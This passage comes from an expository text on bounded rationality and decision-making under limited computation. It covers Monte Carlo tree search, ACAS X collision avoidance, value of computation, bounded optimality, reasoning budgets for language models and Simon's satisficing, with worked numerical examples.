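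The tree has (A × C)^H final states, however many states the whole problem has. With 3 actions (A), 10 samples (C) and a depth of 5 (H), it has about 24 million. Sezener writes that a sparse tree avoids the "curse of dimensionality" that affects complete trees. Kearns, Mansour and Ng proved that for any margin of error, one can choose C and H without regard to the number of states and still get a policy within that margin of optimal.

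With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a program has to look 44 steps ahead before the rewards it leaves out fall below 1% of the greatest possible total. With 3 actions and 10 samples per action at each step, that means 30^44 final states, or about 10^65. The guarantee is therefore useful in practice only for short horizons or steep discounting.

Small samples also miss rare events. If the program simulates the mountain road ten times, 35% of the time there will be no rockfall in the sample, and it will value route A at 10. There will be two or more rockfalls 26% of the time, and it will wrongly choose the valley. That mistake lowers expected utility by only a point, because the two roads are nearly equal. But if an action has a one-in-a-thousand chance of an outcome worth −20,000, that chance lowers the action's expected utility by about 20, and a hundred simulations will miss it nine times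 out of ten.

### Growing the tree where it looks promising

Sparse sampling gives a hopeless move as many samples as a good one. Monte Carlo tree search uses its early simulations to decide where to run the later ones. It repeats four steps:

- Starting from the current position, it follows the tree it has built so far, choosing a move at each point by a formula, until it reaches a position with an untried move.
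- It plays that move and adds the new position to the tree.
- It plays on quickly from there, often with random moves, until the game ends. Some programs use an evaluation function instead.
- It adds the result to the running average of every move on the path.

In UCT, the best-known version, the program chooses the move a with the highest value of

average result of a + c × √(ln N / n)

where N is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, n is the number that tried move a there, and c sets how much the program explores. The square root is large for moves that the program has rarely tried. Suppose that after 100 simulations, with c = 1, the record for three moves is as follows.

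| Move | Times tried | Average result | Exploration term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| B | 35 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.86 |
| C | 5 | 0.40 | 0.96 | 1.36 |

The program tries C next, although C has the worst average, because five trials are weak evidence. If C's average stays at 0.40, the program will try it 17 times in a row before going back to B.

Sezener notes that UCT finds the best action if it has unlimited time. With limited time, its averages can be misleading. Suppose a move wins against 34 of Black's 35 replies and loses to the other. Against random replies it wins 97% of the time, so it looks excellent until the search finds the losing reply and visits it often enough to pull down the average. The search can take much longer to find a refutation several moves deep. The program can stop after any number of simulations and play its best move so far, but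 nobody can say in general how far that move is from the best one.

The formula also comes from a different problem, in which a gambler chooses among several slot machines and keeps every payout, so the formula avoids options that seem likely to lose. A simulated loss only takes time, and may provide information that improves the final decision. Sezener concludes that UCT therefore explores too little, and favours choosing simulations by how much they are expected to improve that decision.

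### Learning the values

A program can also learn its evaluation function from experience. It starts with rough estimates and corrects them as it goes. After a move from state s to state s′ with reward r, it applies the rule

V(s) ← V(s) + α × [ r + γ × V(s′) − V(s) ]

where α sets the size of the correction. If the vehicle leaves a junction with an estimated value of 3, receives no reward on the way, and arrives at a junction with an estimated value of 5, then with α = 0.1 and no discounting the first estimate rises to 3.2. Over many trips, news of good and bad endings spreads backwards through the map, much as it does in dynamic programming, but the program only has to do the work for places that it visits.

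If the program keeps a separate estimate for each state, visits every state often enough and gradually reduces α, its estimates converge on the true values of the policy it is following. This takes too long with a trillion states, so designers use a neural network that gives similar states similar values. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which in 2017 learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, used such a network to evaluate positions and to suggest which moves its Monte Carlo tree search should try first. The proof of convergence generally doesn't hold for a network. The network can also be badly wrong about kinds of position that were rare in training, and its output may give no sign of the error.

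### A table for avoiding collisions

Aircraft collision avoidance is a small enough problem for nearly exhaustive evaluation. Airliners carry a system called TCAS, which in the last minute or so before a possible collision tells the pilots to climb, descend or level off. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss et al., 2025) describes its logic as a collection of heuristic rules. TCAS extends both flight paths in straight lines, assumes the pilot will respond after five seconds, and compares a standard climb with a standard descent. It picks the direction that leaves more vertical distance between the aircraft, then the gentlest manoeuvre that leaves enough.

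In simulations, TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and about 62 if both have it and both crews obey. But it plans for a single predicted future and raises many unnecessary alarms. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, more than 80% of its alerts occur when the aircraft are safely and intentionally separated. Engineers have found its rules hard to improve, because a small change to one can unpredictably affect both collisions and alerts.

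Its intended successor, ACAS X, replaces the rules with a Markov decision process. In the version that gives vertical instructions, a state consists of five variables: the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the previous instruction, and the time until the aircraft are no longer horizontally separated. In the flight model, the other aircraft accelerates randomly and the pilot responds after a random delay. A collision carries a large penalty, and issuing, strengthening or reversing an instruction carries a smaller one.

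The developers solve this model in advance by dynamic programming. They start from the moment of possible collision and work backwards, computing the expected value of each instruction in each state and storing the results in a table. In flight, the system looks up its current state and picks the instruction with the best value, which takes very little computation.

Some of the resulting behaviour would be hard to write as a rule. In a simplified example from Katz and colleagues, two aircraft in level flight approach each other at nearly the same altitude. While they are still far apart, the best action is to issue no instruction, because it will soon be clearer whether the other aircraft will pass above or below. The table also gives no instruction just before a collision that no manoeuvre can prevent, since an instruction would add a penalty without changing the outcome.

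The table exists only because the developers kept the model small. If each variable took 20 values, five variables would give 3.2 million states. The horizontal version of the logic needs seven variables, which would give 1.28 billion. The vertical version avoids this growth by compressing the whole horizontal situation into one number, the time remaining. The developers also have to divide continuous quantities such as altitude into steps that are fine enough to capture what matters but coarse enough to compute. Katz and colleagues mention deep reinforcement learning as a way to avoid these steps, but describe such techniques as often brittle.

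The sensors are imperfect, so the real problem is partially observed, the kind that is PSPACE-complete. ACAS X uses an approximation called QMDP. The developers solve the problem as if the state were always visible. In flight, the system assigns a probability to each state it might be in and uses those probabilities to weight the table's values when averaging them. QMDP wrongly values each action as though all uncertainty would vanish one step later. In the example of the two roads, where waiting lowers utility by 1, it would value waiting at 8.3 even if no road report were coming, when the correct value is 4 − 1 = 3. This error probably does less harm in the air, where new surveillance data keep arriving whichever instruction the system gives.

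When several aircraft are nearby, ACAS X looks up the values for each intruder separately, which avoids the vastly larger joint table that three or four aircraft would require. It then applies Simon's max-min rule instead of maximising expected utility, picking the instruction whose lowest expected utility across the intruders is highest.

The developers spent 15 months repeatedly adjusting the logic and simulating the results, until the logic struck an acceptable balance between safety and alerts. The system maximises expected utility, but its designers chose the utilities partly by looking at the behaviour they produced. The costs in the model therefore don't represent anyone's considered view of how bad a reversed instruction is compared with a collision.

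### Simulated results and certification

The most detailed comparison is in the *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation. ACAS Xa is the version for airliners. The evaluators built a statistical model of close encounters from over 12 million flight hours of European radar data and simulated the equivalent of about 30 billion hours. When pilots followed their instructions, the safety benefit was 16% to 24% greater than with TCAS, depending on whether the other aircraft broadcast its position. When one pilot ignored the instruction, the benefit was about 47% greater. ACAS Xa also issued about 60% fewer instructions.

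The figure for disobedient pilots may matter most in practice. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimates that only 65% of pilots comply with instructions to climb and 70% with instructions to descend, according to the aviation news service The Air Current. Fewer false alarms might raise those rates, but that benefit would not show up in a simulation with a fixed pilot model.

ACAS Xa did worse than TCAS on some measures. TCAS was slightly more effective between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft were equipped. ACAS Xa issued an instruction in 85% of very close encounters, against 97% for TCAS. The aircraft converged very slowly in all the missing cases, and EUROCONTROL found no loss of safety from them. In encounters with an unequipped aircraft, ACAS Xa failed 104 times to give a warning at least five seconds before the instruction, against 71 times for TCAS. EUROCONTROL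 recommended accepting the system but monitoring it in service, partly because the radar data came mostly from 2015 and 2016 and future traffic may differ.

Airlines have been slow to benefit. The FAA approved a standard for ACAS Xa in 2020 and stopped taking applications for new TCAS designs in 2022. *Collision Avoidance Systems* (Maggard, 2023), an FAA presentation, reported that no manufacturer had applied for certification and that the agency had granted none. By March 2026, the FAA had not certified any commercial version, according to The Air Current. European rules did not allow ACAS Xa in 2023, but regulators there and in the United States have since acted to permit it, according to FlightGlobal's *Collision-avoidance* (January 2026). *FAA Status Report* (2026), from the American avionics standards body RTCA, lists an FAA order signed in February 2026 that covers ACAS Xu, the version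 for uncrewed aircraft.

After an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, US accident investigators recommended making ACAS X compulsory. The airliner version, ACAS Xa, would not have told the airliner's crew to climb or descend, because the collision happened at about 300 feet and both TCAS and ACAS Xa suppress such instructions below 1,000 feet. The designers of ACAS Xa kept this limit for compatibility with TCAS, so improving the values in its table would have made no difference. In a simulation of the accident, a prototype of the helicopter version gave the helicopter's crew a traffic warning 73 seconds before impact.

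### Compressing and checking the table

The table must fit in an aircraft's avionics, and it needs an entry for every combination of state and instruction. Researchers have shrunk it with standard compression, and have also trained neural networks to reproduce its values. A network takes up less space but is harder to check, because an engineer can inspect any entry in a table but can't test every input in the continuous range a network accepts.

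This problem helped to start the field of neural network verification, which proves mathematically how a network behaves over a whole range of inputs. In an example from Katz and colleagues, the network should always recommend an upward manoeuvre if both aircraft are in level flight and the other one is below. In the common type of network whose units are either off or pass on their input unchanged, fixing which units are on turns the network into a linear formula whose properties are easy to check. However, a network with 300 units has 2^300 on-off patterns, about 2 × 10^90, so a verifier has to rule out large groups of patterns at once, much as alpha-beta rules out moves. If it succeeds, it has proved the property for every input in the range. The network could still give bad advice there if the table it was trained to copy had the wrong cost for a reversed instruction.

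## Choosing how much to compute

The developers of ACAS X do almost all of its computing before take-off, so the system never has to choose in flight whether to compute for longer, whereas a chess program with a clock does. Savage suspected that adding a penalty for thinking to expected-utility theory would lead to a paradox, but Good added one. His type II rationality, which he set out in 1971, includes this penalty, and ordinary type I rationality leaves it out.

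On this view, a computation is an action like any other, except that it changes the program's beliefs instead of the world. A chess program, for example, chooses which position to examine next and whether to examine another. Good proposed a simple and nearly practical procedure for making these choices, though Russell and Subramanian consider it far from optimal.

### What a computation is worth

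Suppose action A is worth 10 for certain, and action B is worth either 4 or 14 with equal chance. The program could work out which, but this would take time. If it acts at once it takes A, because B is worth only 9 on average. If it computes first, half the time it finds that B is worth 14 and takes B, and otherwise it takes A. The expected result is

0.5 × 14 + 0.5 × 10 = 12

Computing raises the expected result from 10 to 12, so it is justified only if the resources it uses are worth less than 2. The calculation is the same as for the road report, except that the program's existing information already implied the answer.

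In 1991 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald formalised this idea as the value of computation. For a single computation c, it is

VOC(c) = E[value of the best action after c] − value of the best action now − cost of c

where E stands for the expected value over the possible results of c. If no computation has a positive value, the program should stop and act.

A computation is worth something only if it could change the action. Suppose a program must choose between action A, whose value it knows, and action B, which is equally likely to be worth 4 or 14. If A is worth 9, the same as B's average, learning B's value gains 2.5 on average. If A is worth 13, the decision is less close and the gain is only 0.5. If B could be worth only 4 or 9, learning which would gain nothing, because the program could take A in both cases and do no worse.

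### Why one-step estimates stop too early

Few computations settle a question outright. Suppose the program can only run a rough simulation of B, which gives the right verdict 60% of the time. After one favourable verdict, the probability that B is worth 14 is 0.6, so B is worth

0.6 × 14 + 0.4 × 4 = 10

One favourable result raises B's expected value only to that of A, so a single simulation can't improve the choice. But two favourable results in a row raise the probability to 0.69 and B's value to 10.9. This happens 26% of the time, so the expected gain is 0.24. If each simulation reduces utility by 0.1 and the program stops after an unfavourable first result, the expected reduction is 0.15. The plan is therefore worth carrying out, although a program that estimated the value of the first simulation alone would never start.

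The meta-greedy policy values each computation as if it were the last. Callaway, Gul and colleagues point out in *Learning to select computations* (2017) that this policy is optimal when each computation adds less than the one before, but otherwise deliberates too little. In their main example, an emergency manager must decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado arrives. Failing to evacuate a city that the tornado hits is so harmful that one reassuring simulation can't justify leaving people where they are, but several might.

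To avoid stopping too early, a program has to plan its computations as it would plan a journey. Callaway and colleagues describe this as a metalevel Markov decision process, in which the states are the program's possible beliefs. The actions are the computations it can run, plus one that stops deliberation. The transition probabilities describe how each computation is likely to change those beliefs. Each computation has a negative reward for the resources it uses, and stopping yields the expected value of the action that looks best at that point. In the example of A and B, a belief state is a count of favourable and unfavourable verdicts, and the program can work backwards through a tree of possible counts.

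Most metalevel problems are too large to solve this way, so Callaway and colleagues trained a program to estimate the value of a computation. If more computing never makes the expected decision worse, the benefit of continuing must lie between the benefit of one more computation and that of perfect information. In the example of A and B, these limits are 0 and 2. Their method estimates the value by taking a weighted average of the two limits and subtracting a multiple of the penalty for the computation. It finds the weights by trial and error.

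The learned policy was tested on a small problem whose optimal policy could be computed exactly. The program has to predict which of two outcomes will occur, such as whether a share price will rise or fall, and gains 1 for a correct prediction or loses 1 for a wrong one. It starts from even odds and can first gather up to 29 pieces of evidence, each of which carries a penalty. The meta-greedy policy does badly because, once the evidence favours one outcome, one more piece can at most bring the odds back to even, so by itself it appears worthless. The learned policy never scored more than 5.19% below the optimum. It beat the meta-greedy policy by 20.3% on average, counting only the penalties at which the optimal policy used more than one piece of evidence. When the penalty was high, the best weights left only the one-step estimate, which suggests that the greedy rule is mainly a problem when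 the penalty for computing is low.

The value of a computation can also depend on what the program will have time to do later. In an example from Sezener, a chess player who is short of time ignores a complicated move because starting to analyse it is useless if she can't finish.

### The regress

Choosing computations well takes computation too. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, set the problem out in symbols. Instead of choosing the policy π with the highest utility U(π), a program that reasons about its own reasoning maximises

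U(π) − C(π)

where C(π) is the cost of evaluating the policy. But if we call this difference U′(π), the program is again maximising a function exactly, which has a cost of its own, C′(π). Subtracting that cost produces a third problem, and so on without end.

Sezener reports a proof by Christopher Lin and colleagues that, for a general class of problems, optimal metareasoning is computationally harder than the reasoning it controls. The emergency manager could spend longer finding the best order for her simulations than running them all. Sezener thinks that with a good reasoner, perfect metareasoning would often do worse than none, because it would reach the same decision after more computation.

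In practice, a program can stop the regress by metareasoning only approximately. Nicholas Hay and colleagues improved the UCT search method by estimating the value of information only when choosing which first move to simulate, and using the usual UCT formula for every later choice. This works, but Good's definition doesn't explain why it is rational. Russell and Subramanian observe that if the aim is the best deliberation for a single decision, it is hard to see how an agent could justify anything less.

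### Optimising over programs

Their solution is to change what the designer optimises. They begin with an agent function f, which assigns an action to every possible history of observations. The value V(f, E) is the expected utility that results when an agent behaves in this way in a set of environments E, weighted by their probabilities. A perfectly rational agent has the function

f_opt = the f that maximises V(f, E)

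This definition doesn't mention a machine, and usually no machine can implement the function. Let M be a computer and l a program that runs on it. Running l on M produces an agent function, Agent(l, M), which includes every moment when the agent does nothing because it is still computing. An agent function is feasible for M if some program produces it on M.

Feasibility is stricter than computability, which requires only that a program return the right answer eventually. A chess program that searches every line to the end computes the best move, but Russell and Subramanian estimate that it may take 10^50 times too long, so its agent function is to make no move before its time runs out. They call the ability to return the right answer eventually "calculative rationality", and regard it as the standard that AI researchers had mostly pursued.

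A bounded-optimal agent runs the program

l_opt = the l that maximises V(l, M, E)

where l ranges over the programs that M can run. Some program must meet this standard, because M can hold only a finite number of them. With 8 megabytes of memory, the number of possible programs has about 20 million digits. Few of them play legal chess, but at least one has the best expected results under tournament conditions.

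Suppose a machine repeatedly chooses between A and B. A is always worth 10. In half the decisions B is worth 4 or 14, and in the other half it is worth 4 or 11. Working out B's exact value costs 1, which is worthwhile only in the first kind of decision. Compare three programs:

- One always takes A, and averages 10.
- One always works out B's value first, and averages 0.5 × (12 − 1) + 0.5 × (10.5 − 1) = 10.25.
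- One first checks which kind of decision it faces, at a cost of m, and works out B's value only in the first kind. It averages 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × 10 − m = 10.5 − m.

If the check reduces utility by 0.1, the program that metareasons is the best of the three. If it reduces utility by 0.3, the program that always computes is better, even though the computation is wasted in half its decisions. The utility lost to metareasoning is counted in the same sum as every other loss, so there is no further level to optimise. Russell and Subramanian use this approach to derive optimal programs for a simple mail-sorting machine with various kinds of deadline.

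Nobody can therefore judge a single action by this standard. A forum post, *The Bellman equation does not apply to bounded rationality*, illustrates this with a function that scrambles strings and is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The program is given a scrambled string and has to guess how many times the letter "e" occurred in the original, which was 128 characters drawn at random from 16 symbols. The average is 8, so a program that always guesses 8 does about as well as any program can. (The post gives 32, apparently through a slip in arithmetic.) The original string in the post contains 10, so 10 would have been the better guess. But a program could give that answer reliably only by storing it, and no machine can store answers for more than a tiny fraction of the possible strings. A commenter pointed out that the post's function can scramble two strings into the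 same output, so a one-to-one function would make a cleaner example.

### Allowing for a faster machine

Exact bounded optimality is fragile, because a slightly faster processor or a little more memory may change which program is best. Computer scientists avoid a similar problem with ordinary algorithms by ignoring constant factors in running time. Russell and Subramanian do the same in defining asymptotic bounded optimality. Let n measure the complexity of an environment, and let V*(l, M, n) be the lowest value that program l achieves on machine M in any environment of that complexity. The program l is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there are fixed numbers k and n₀ such that

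V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n)

for every other program l′ and every n above n₀, where kM is a machine k times as fast. In other words, given a machine that is faster by some fixed factor, the program does at least as well as any rival on the original machine.

Plain search in chess fails this test. Suppose a task of complexity n requires looking n moves ahead before a deadline. At ten moves, a full search scores about 26 million times as many positions as alpha-beta pruning with ideal move ordering. At twenty moves the ratio is about 1.4 × 10^15, and it keeps growing with n, so no fixed k is large enough. But the definition permits a k of a billion, and Russell and Subramanian concede that a program which needed an enormous k would be of little use.

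### Who finds the best program

The definition of bounded optimality doesn't explain how to find the optimal program. Russell and Subramanian say they can't yet name the best chess program for an 8-megabyte computer. Iris van Rooij and colleagues, cited by Icard, found that identifying the best strategy under resource limits is often as hard as solving the original task. Later research extended this result to evolution, which can't be expected to find the best strategy either.

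Icard answers that optimality here is an external standard, which an observer uses to assess a program. The program doesn't have to calculate or even represent it. Sometimes any deliberation would be a waste, and a program that acts without deliberating then meets the standard. The regress is therefore not an objection to the definition. But the designer still faces it when choosing a program, because searching for programs takes time and computation, and so does deciding how long to search.

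The designer is in a better position than the program, though, because the designer does the search once and the program may run millions of times. If an improved check raises the average result from 10.25 to 10.4, and developing it uses 100,000 of the same units, the gains make up for the development after about 670,000 decisions. The designer can also work without a deadline. The designer still faces the regress, but it does less harm at this stage, and a rough answer is often good enough.

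Learning can provide part of that rough answer. Russell and Subramanian consider an agent that runs several decision rules in turn and acts on the best. They prove that if each learned rule is within 0.01 of the best rule of its speed, and each estimate of a rule's quality is accurate to within 0.01, the assembled program is very likely to be within 0.03 of the best program of this type. The guarantee holds only for one simple design in an environment that stays the same. A program that keeps learning in a changing environment may have no stable best version.

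Engineers have also automated some of the designer's search. Automated machine learning tools choose a learning algorithm and its settings for a given dataset, usually by generating candidates, training them and measuring their errors. Each trial takes a lot of computation, so the tool has to ration them. Hüllermeier, Mohr and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning*, treat this rationing as metareasoning. For example, auto-sklearn starts with methods that worked well on earlier data, and ML-Plan decides when to stop looking for new candidates and re-examine the most promising ones. Hüllermeier and colleagues doubt that any existing tool's metareasoning is provably optimal, and most tools still rely on a time limit that somebody has to set.

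### Charging for departures from a default

Ortega and colleagues conclude from the regress that no agent can fully account for the resources its own deliberation uses. They instead imagine an agent that tries to maximise its utility until it unexpectedly runs out of resources. To an observer, the agent seems to have weighed utility against the resources used in deliberation.

To measure this cost, they start from a default policy Q, which gives the probability of each choice before deliberation. Deliberation changes these probabilities to P. The agent's objective is

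Σ P(x) × U(x) − (1/α) × Σ P(x) × log [P(x) / Q(x)]

The first sum is expected utility. The second measures how far P departs from Q, and is zero if they are the same. The number α sets their relative weight, so a large α means a small penalty for departing from Q. The best policy gives each option a probability proportional to Q(x) × e^(αU(x)).

Suppose A is worth 10 and B is worth 9 on average, the default is to choose each half the time, and α = 1.

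| Policy | Expected utility | Charge | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the default | 9.50 | 0 | 9.50 |
| Choose A 73% of the time | 9.73 | 0.11 | 9.62 |
| Always choose A | 10.00 | 0.69 | 9.31 |

The best policy sometimes takes the worse option, because the gain from removing the remaining randomness would not justify the extra computation. With α = 5, the best policy takes A more than 99% of the time, and it approaches ordinary maximisation as α increases further.

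The logarithm comes from a model of search in which the agent draws options at random from the default until it finds one in a target set. If the target contains one option in a hundred, the search takes a hundred draws on average. Ortega and colleagues require that narrowing the options to a tenth, and then to a tenth of those, count as the same effort as narrowing them to a hundredth at once, and only a logarithm satisfies this requirement.

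The theory leads to a search method that doesn't examine every option. The program draws options from the default and accepts each with probability e^(α(U − U*)), where U*, the highest possible utility, serves as a kind of aspiration level. Ortega and colleagues simulated this with a million policies whose utilities were the squares of evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1. With α = 10, the program would accept an option after about 19 draws on average, and the accepted option's utility would average about 0.89. It would need no more draws on average for a billion options with the same spread of utilities.

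The formula is, however, a questionable measure of how much computing a search takes. Finding a one-in-a-million option takes a thousand times as many draws as finding a one-in-a-thousand option, but the formula's penalty only doubles. If computing time were billed by the second, the bill would rise a thousandfold. Ortega and colleagues also assume that a single number, α, can represent all of an agent's limits, including time, memory and energy. The formula seems better suited to describing how far an agent departs from its usual behaviour than to deciding when a particular program should stop.

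### Learned reasoning budgets

Language models have made the question commercially important. A model can write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. This often helps, particularly in mathematics and logic, but the developer pays for every token (a word or part of a word) that the model produces. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to apply the value of computation to this problem in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, where they trained models to reason only as much as a question required.

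They scored each chain of thought z, for a question x with correct answer y, by the reward

log π(y | z, x) − log π(y | x) − γ × length of z

where π is the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer, with or without the chain. With γ = 0.1 and length counted in tokens, ten extra tokens have to multiply that probability by about 2.7 to be worth their cost. For each question the model wrote four chains. De Sabbata and colleagues kept those with above-average rewards, trained the original model on them, and repeated the process for five rounds.

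The reward differs from the value of computation in two ways. First, it scores a chain after the model has written it, using the correct answer, whereas the value of computation is estimated beforehand. The trained model doesn't calculate such an estimate either. It acquires a habit because the developers did the metareasoning during training, much as the designer of a bounded-optimal program would. Second, the term log π(y | x) is the same for all four chains, so subtracting their average reward cancels it. The selection therefore compares the chains with one another, not directly with answering immediately.

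De Sabbata and colleagues trained two small Meta models on science, common-sense, mathematics and logic questions. They compared their method, RaM, with two others. One prompts the original models with worked examples, and the other, STaR, trains a model on its own reasoning chains that led to correct answers.

| Model | Method | Rescaled accuracy | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Prompting | 34.8% | 262 |
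| | STaR | 47.4% | 223 |
| | RaM | 50.1% | 171 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Prompting | 56.4% | 254 |
| | STaR | 61.9% | 215 |
| | RaM | 63.5% | 146 |

RaM used 23% fewer tokens than STaR on the smaller model and 32% fewer on the larger. Its advantage in accuracy was within the margin of error for both. On a separate test on subjects outside the training data, RaM used 28% to 36% fewer tokens. Its accuracy was 2.5 points higher than STaR's on the smaller model and 3.8 points lower on the larger, again with overlapping margins of error.

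The evidence is mixed on whether the models learned to adapt to a question's difficulty or just to write less. De Sabbata and colleagues called a question easy if the untrained model could answer it without reasoning. The smaller RaM model wrote chains that were 50% shorter on easy questions than on hard ones, compared with 34% for STaR. For the larger model the figures were 36.0% and 35.9%, so RaM shortened the chains but made their length no more responsive to difficulty than STaR did.

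By 2025 developers were training much stronger models to reason at length, and researchers had turned to shortening that reasoning. De Sabbata and colleagues describe several of these efforts in a later revision of their paper. Daman Arora and Andrea Zanette shortened the chains of thought of large reasoning models in mathematics by subtracting a length penalty from the reward for correct answers. Other researchers merged the weights of a model that reasons at length with those of one that answers briefly. CoT-Valve and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet let a person decide how long the model reasons, though that person may not know how hard the question is.

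De Sabbata and colleagues tested only questions with short, checkable answers. They note that the reward for an AI agent that uses tools would have to include the cost of its calls to outside software as well as the cost of its tokens.

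## Stopping at good enough

To decide whether one more computation is worthwhile, a program needs an estimate of what that computation will find. Simon's chooser doesn't need this estimate, only a way to find options and a standard for judging whether an option is good enough.

Simon's main example in 1955 was a person selling a house. Offers arrive one at a time, and the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. The seller considers $15,000 acceptable and takes the first offer of at least that much. This standard treats $16,000 and $25,000 as equally acceptable, although any sensible seller would prefer $25,000. Simon answers this objection by noting that the seller never has both offers at once. He adds that a pass-or-fail standard may still be a fair approximation if extra money matters much less once the seller has enough.

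Finding a good enough option can take far less work than finding the best one. In chess, there are about 10^24 ways to play eight moves by each player. Simon took two middle-game positions, looked for a move that seemed to lead to a clear win, and checked Black's replies to that move only. He had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each position. This count does not measure the quality of the moves he found.

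The standard can have several parts. Someone looking for a job might set one minimum for salary and another for climate, and take the first job that meets both. They don't need to decide how much salary a sunny day is worth, so the method works even for people whose preferences violate completeness. But it also rejects a job that falls slightly short on salary, even if the job is superb in every other way.

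Simon's aspiration level rises when acceptable options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. A chooser who finds nothing acceptable can also look for new kinds of option, and Simon describes choosers who mostly do this as more persistent. He gave students and friends a problem in which one choice led to either a large profit or ruin, with no way to compute the odds. They were very reluctant to stick to the choices he had listed and tried to invent safer ones.

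Used-car dealers set prices in much the way Simon described, according to a study of 628 dealers by Florian Artinger and Gerd Gigerenzer. About 97% used some form of satisficing. Most started near the middle of the price range for comparable cars and cut the price by about 3% if the car hadn't sold after 24 days. Two nearly identical cars on the same lot could therefore have quite different prices if one had arrived earlier. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) report in *Satisficing* that a standard economic model matched the average and spread of prices across the market, but didn't predict how dealers changed their prices over time.

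### The best threshold when costs are known

Many economists consider satisficing to be ordinary optimisation with search costs included. A good test of this claim is a case in which the searcher knows those costs.

Suppose that offers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that inspecting each one costs 0.02. If the searcher holds an offer worth t, the next offer beats it with probability 1 − t, and by (1 − t)/2 on average when it does. The expected gain from one more inspection is therefore (1 − t)²/2. The searcher should stop when this gain no longer exceeds the cost:

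(1 − t)² / 2 = 0.02

t = 1 − √(2 × 0.02) = 0.8

One offer in five reaches 0.8, so the search takes five offers on average. The accepted offer is worth 0.9 on average and the inspections cost 0.1, which leaves 0.8. Other thresholds do worse:

| Threshold | Offers inspected | Average accepted offer | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
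| 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.975 | 0.575 |

A satisficer with an aspiration level of 0.8 behaves exactly like an optimiser here, so the economists are right about this case. Artinger and colleagues note that in much of the theory of search, the optimal policy is also to take the first option above a fixed threshold. Simon derived such a policy for selling a house in the appendix to his 1955 paper. The seller's best acceptance price on any day equals what the seller could expect to get by refusing every offer that day and continuing optimally. The seller can find these prices by working backwards from a final day on which the house is certain to sell.

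The claim that a satisficer maximises utility can also be made true by definition, by giving every option that passes a utility of 1 and every other option a utility of 0. But this makes the claim trivial because, as Bales noted, any behaviour fits some utility function.

### When the searcher doesn't know the offers

Simon replies that real sellers can't do the calculation in his appendix, because it requires "virtually complete information" about the offers that will arrive in every later period. A seller without this information starts with a high price, watches what offers come in, and adjusts the price.

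How well a threshold of 0.8 works depends heavily on that information. If the best possible offer is really 0.75, a searcher who insists on 0.8 will reject every offer and pay 0.02 for each one until the money runs out. With the right information, the searcher would have set a threshold of 0.58 and ended up with 0.58 on average after search costs.

Suppose a seller starts at 0.9 and lowers the threshold by 0.1 after every three refusals. This seller nets about 0.77 on average in the original market, where the best policy nets 0.80, and about 0.42 in the poorer market, where the best policy nets 0.58. The adjusting seller does worse than a fully informed one in both markets, but always sells the house and doesn't need to know which market it is.

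An optimiser can reply that the seller should assign probabilities to the possible markets and revise them after each offer. This is reasonable if the seller has grounds for those probabilities and can do the much harder calculation that follows. Without those grounds, the seller still lacks information, now about how likely each market is.

A searcher can sometimes do well without knowing how good the options are. In the secretary problem, an employer sees a known number of candidates in random order, can rank only those seen so far, and must accept or reject each on the spot. When there are many candidates, the employer has the best chance of hiring the best one by rejecting the first 37% and then accepting the next who beats them all. This succeeds about 37% of the time. The rule combines maximising with satisficing, because it is optimal but works by setting an aspiration level from the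 candidates already seen. However, it assumes that the number of candidates is known and that hiring the second-best is no better than hiring the worst. Employers who want a good candidate on average should start choosing sooner.

In his Nobel lecture, Simon said that decision makers can look for either the best solution for a simplified world or a satisfactory solution for a more realistic one. He thought neither approach was better in general.

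### Take-the-best

The defence of satisficing so far is that people and machines often can't do better. Gigerenzer and his colleagues claim that a simple rule can give better results than a method that uses more information and computation, even when the chooser could use either.

Artinger and colleagues limit the claim to particular conditions. Under what they call risk, the chooser knows every possible outcome and its probability, and optimisation is the standard. Under uncertainty, the chooser can't list all the outcomes in advance, so no calculation can identify the best action. In that case, they judge a rule by comparing its results with those of rival rules in the same setting. A rule is ecologically rational to the extent that it suits its environment.

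Their best-known example is take-the-best, a rule for judging which of two things scores higher on something the chooser can't observe. Suppose a program has to predict which of two flats will rent for more. It has four facts, or cues, about each flat and has ranked them by how often each one alone gave the right answer in the past. For example, in past pairs where only one flat was central, the central one had the higher rent 85% of the time.

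| Cue | Past accuracy | Flat X | Flat Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 85% | Yes | Yes |
| Lift | 70% | Yes | No |
| Balcony | 65% | No | Yes |
| Parking | 60% | No | Yes |

The program then works as follows:

- It looks at the most accurate cue. Both flats are central, so this cue can't separate them.
- It moves to the next cue. Flat X has a lift and flat Y doesn't.
- It stops there and predicts that X will have the higher rent. It never looks at the balcony or the parking.

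If no cue separated the flats, the program would guess. Tallying, another simple rule, counts the cues in favour of each flat, giving every cue equal weight. It would pick Y, which has three of the four features.

In 1999, Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared take-the-best with multiple regression, the standard statistical method for weighting several cues at once. They used 20 datasets on subjects ranging from school dropout rates to property prices. On the data used to set up the two methods, regression was right 77% of the time and take-the-best 75%. On new data, take-the-best was slightly more accurate, at 71% to regression's 68%, even though it ignored most of the available information.

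### Bias and variance

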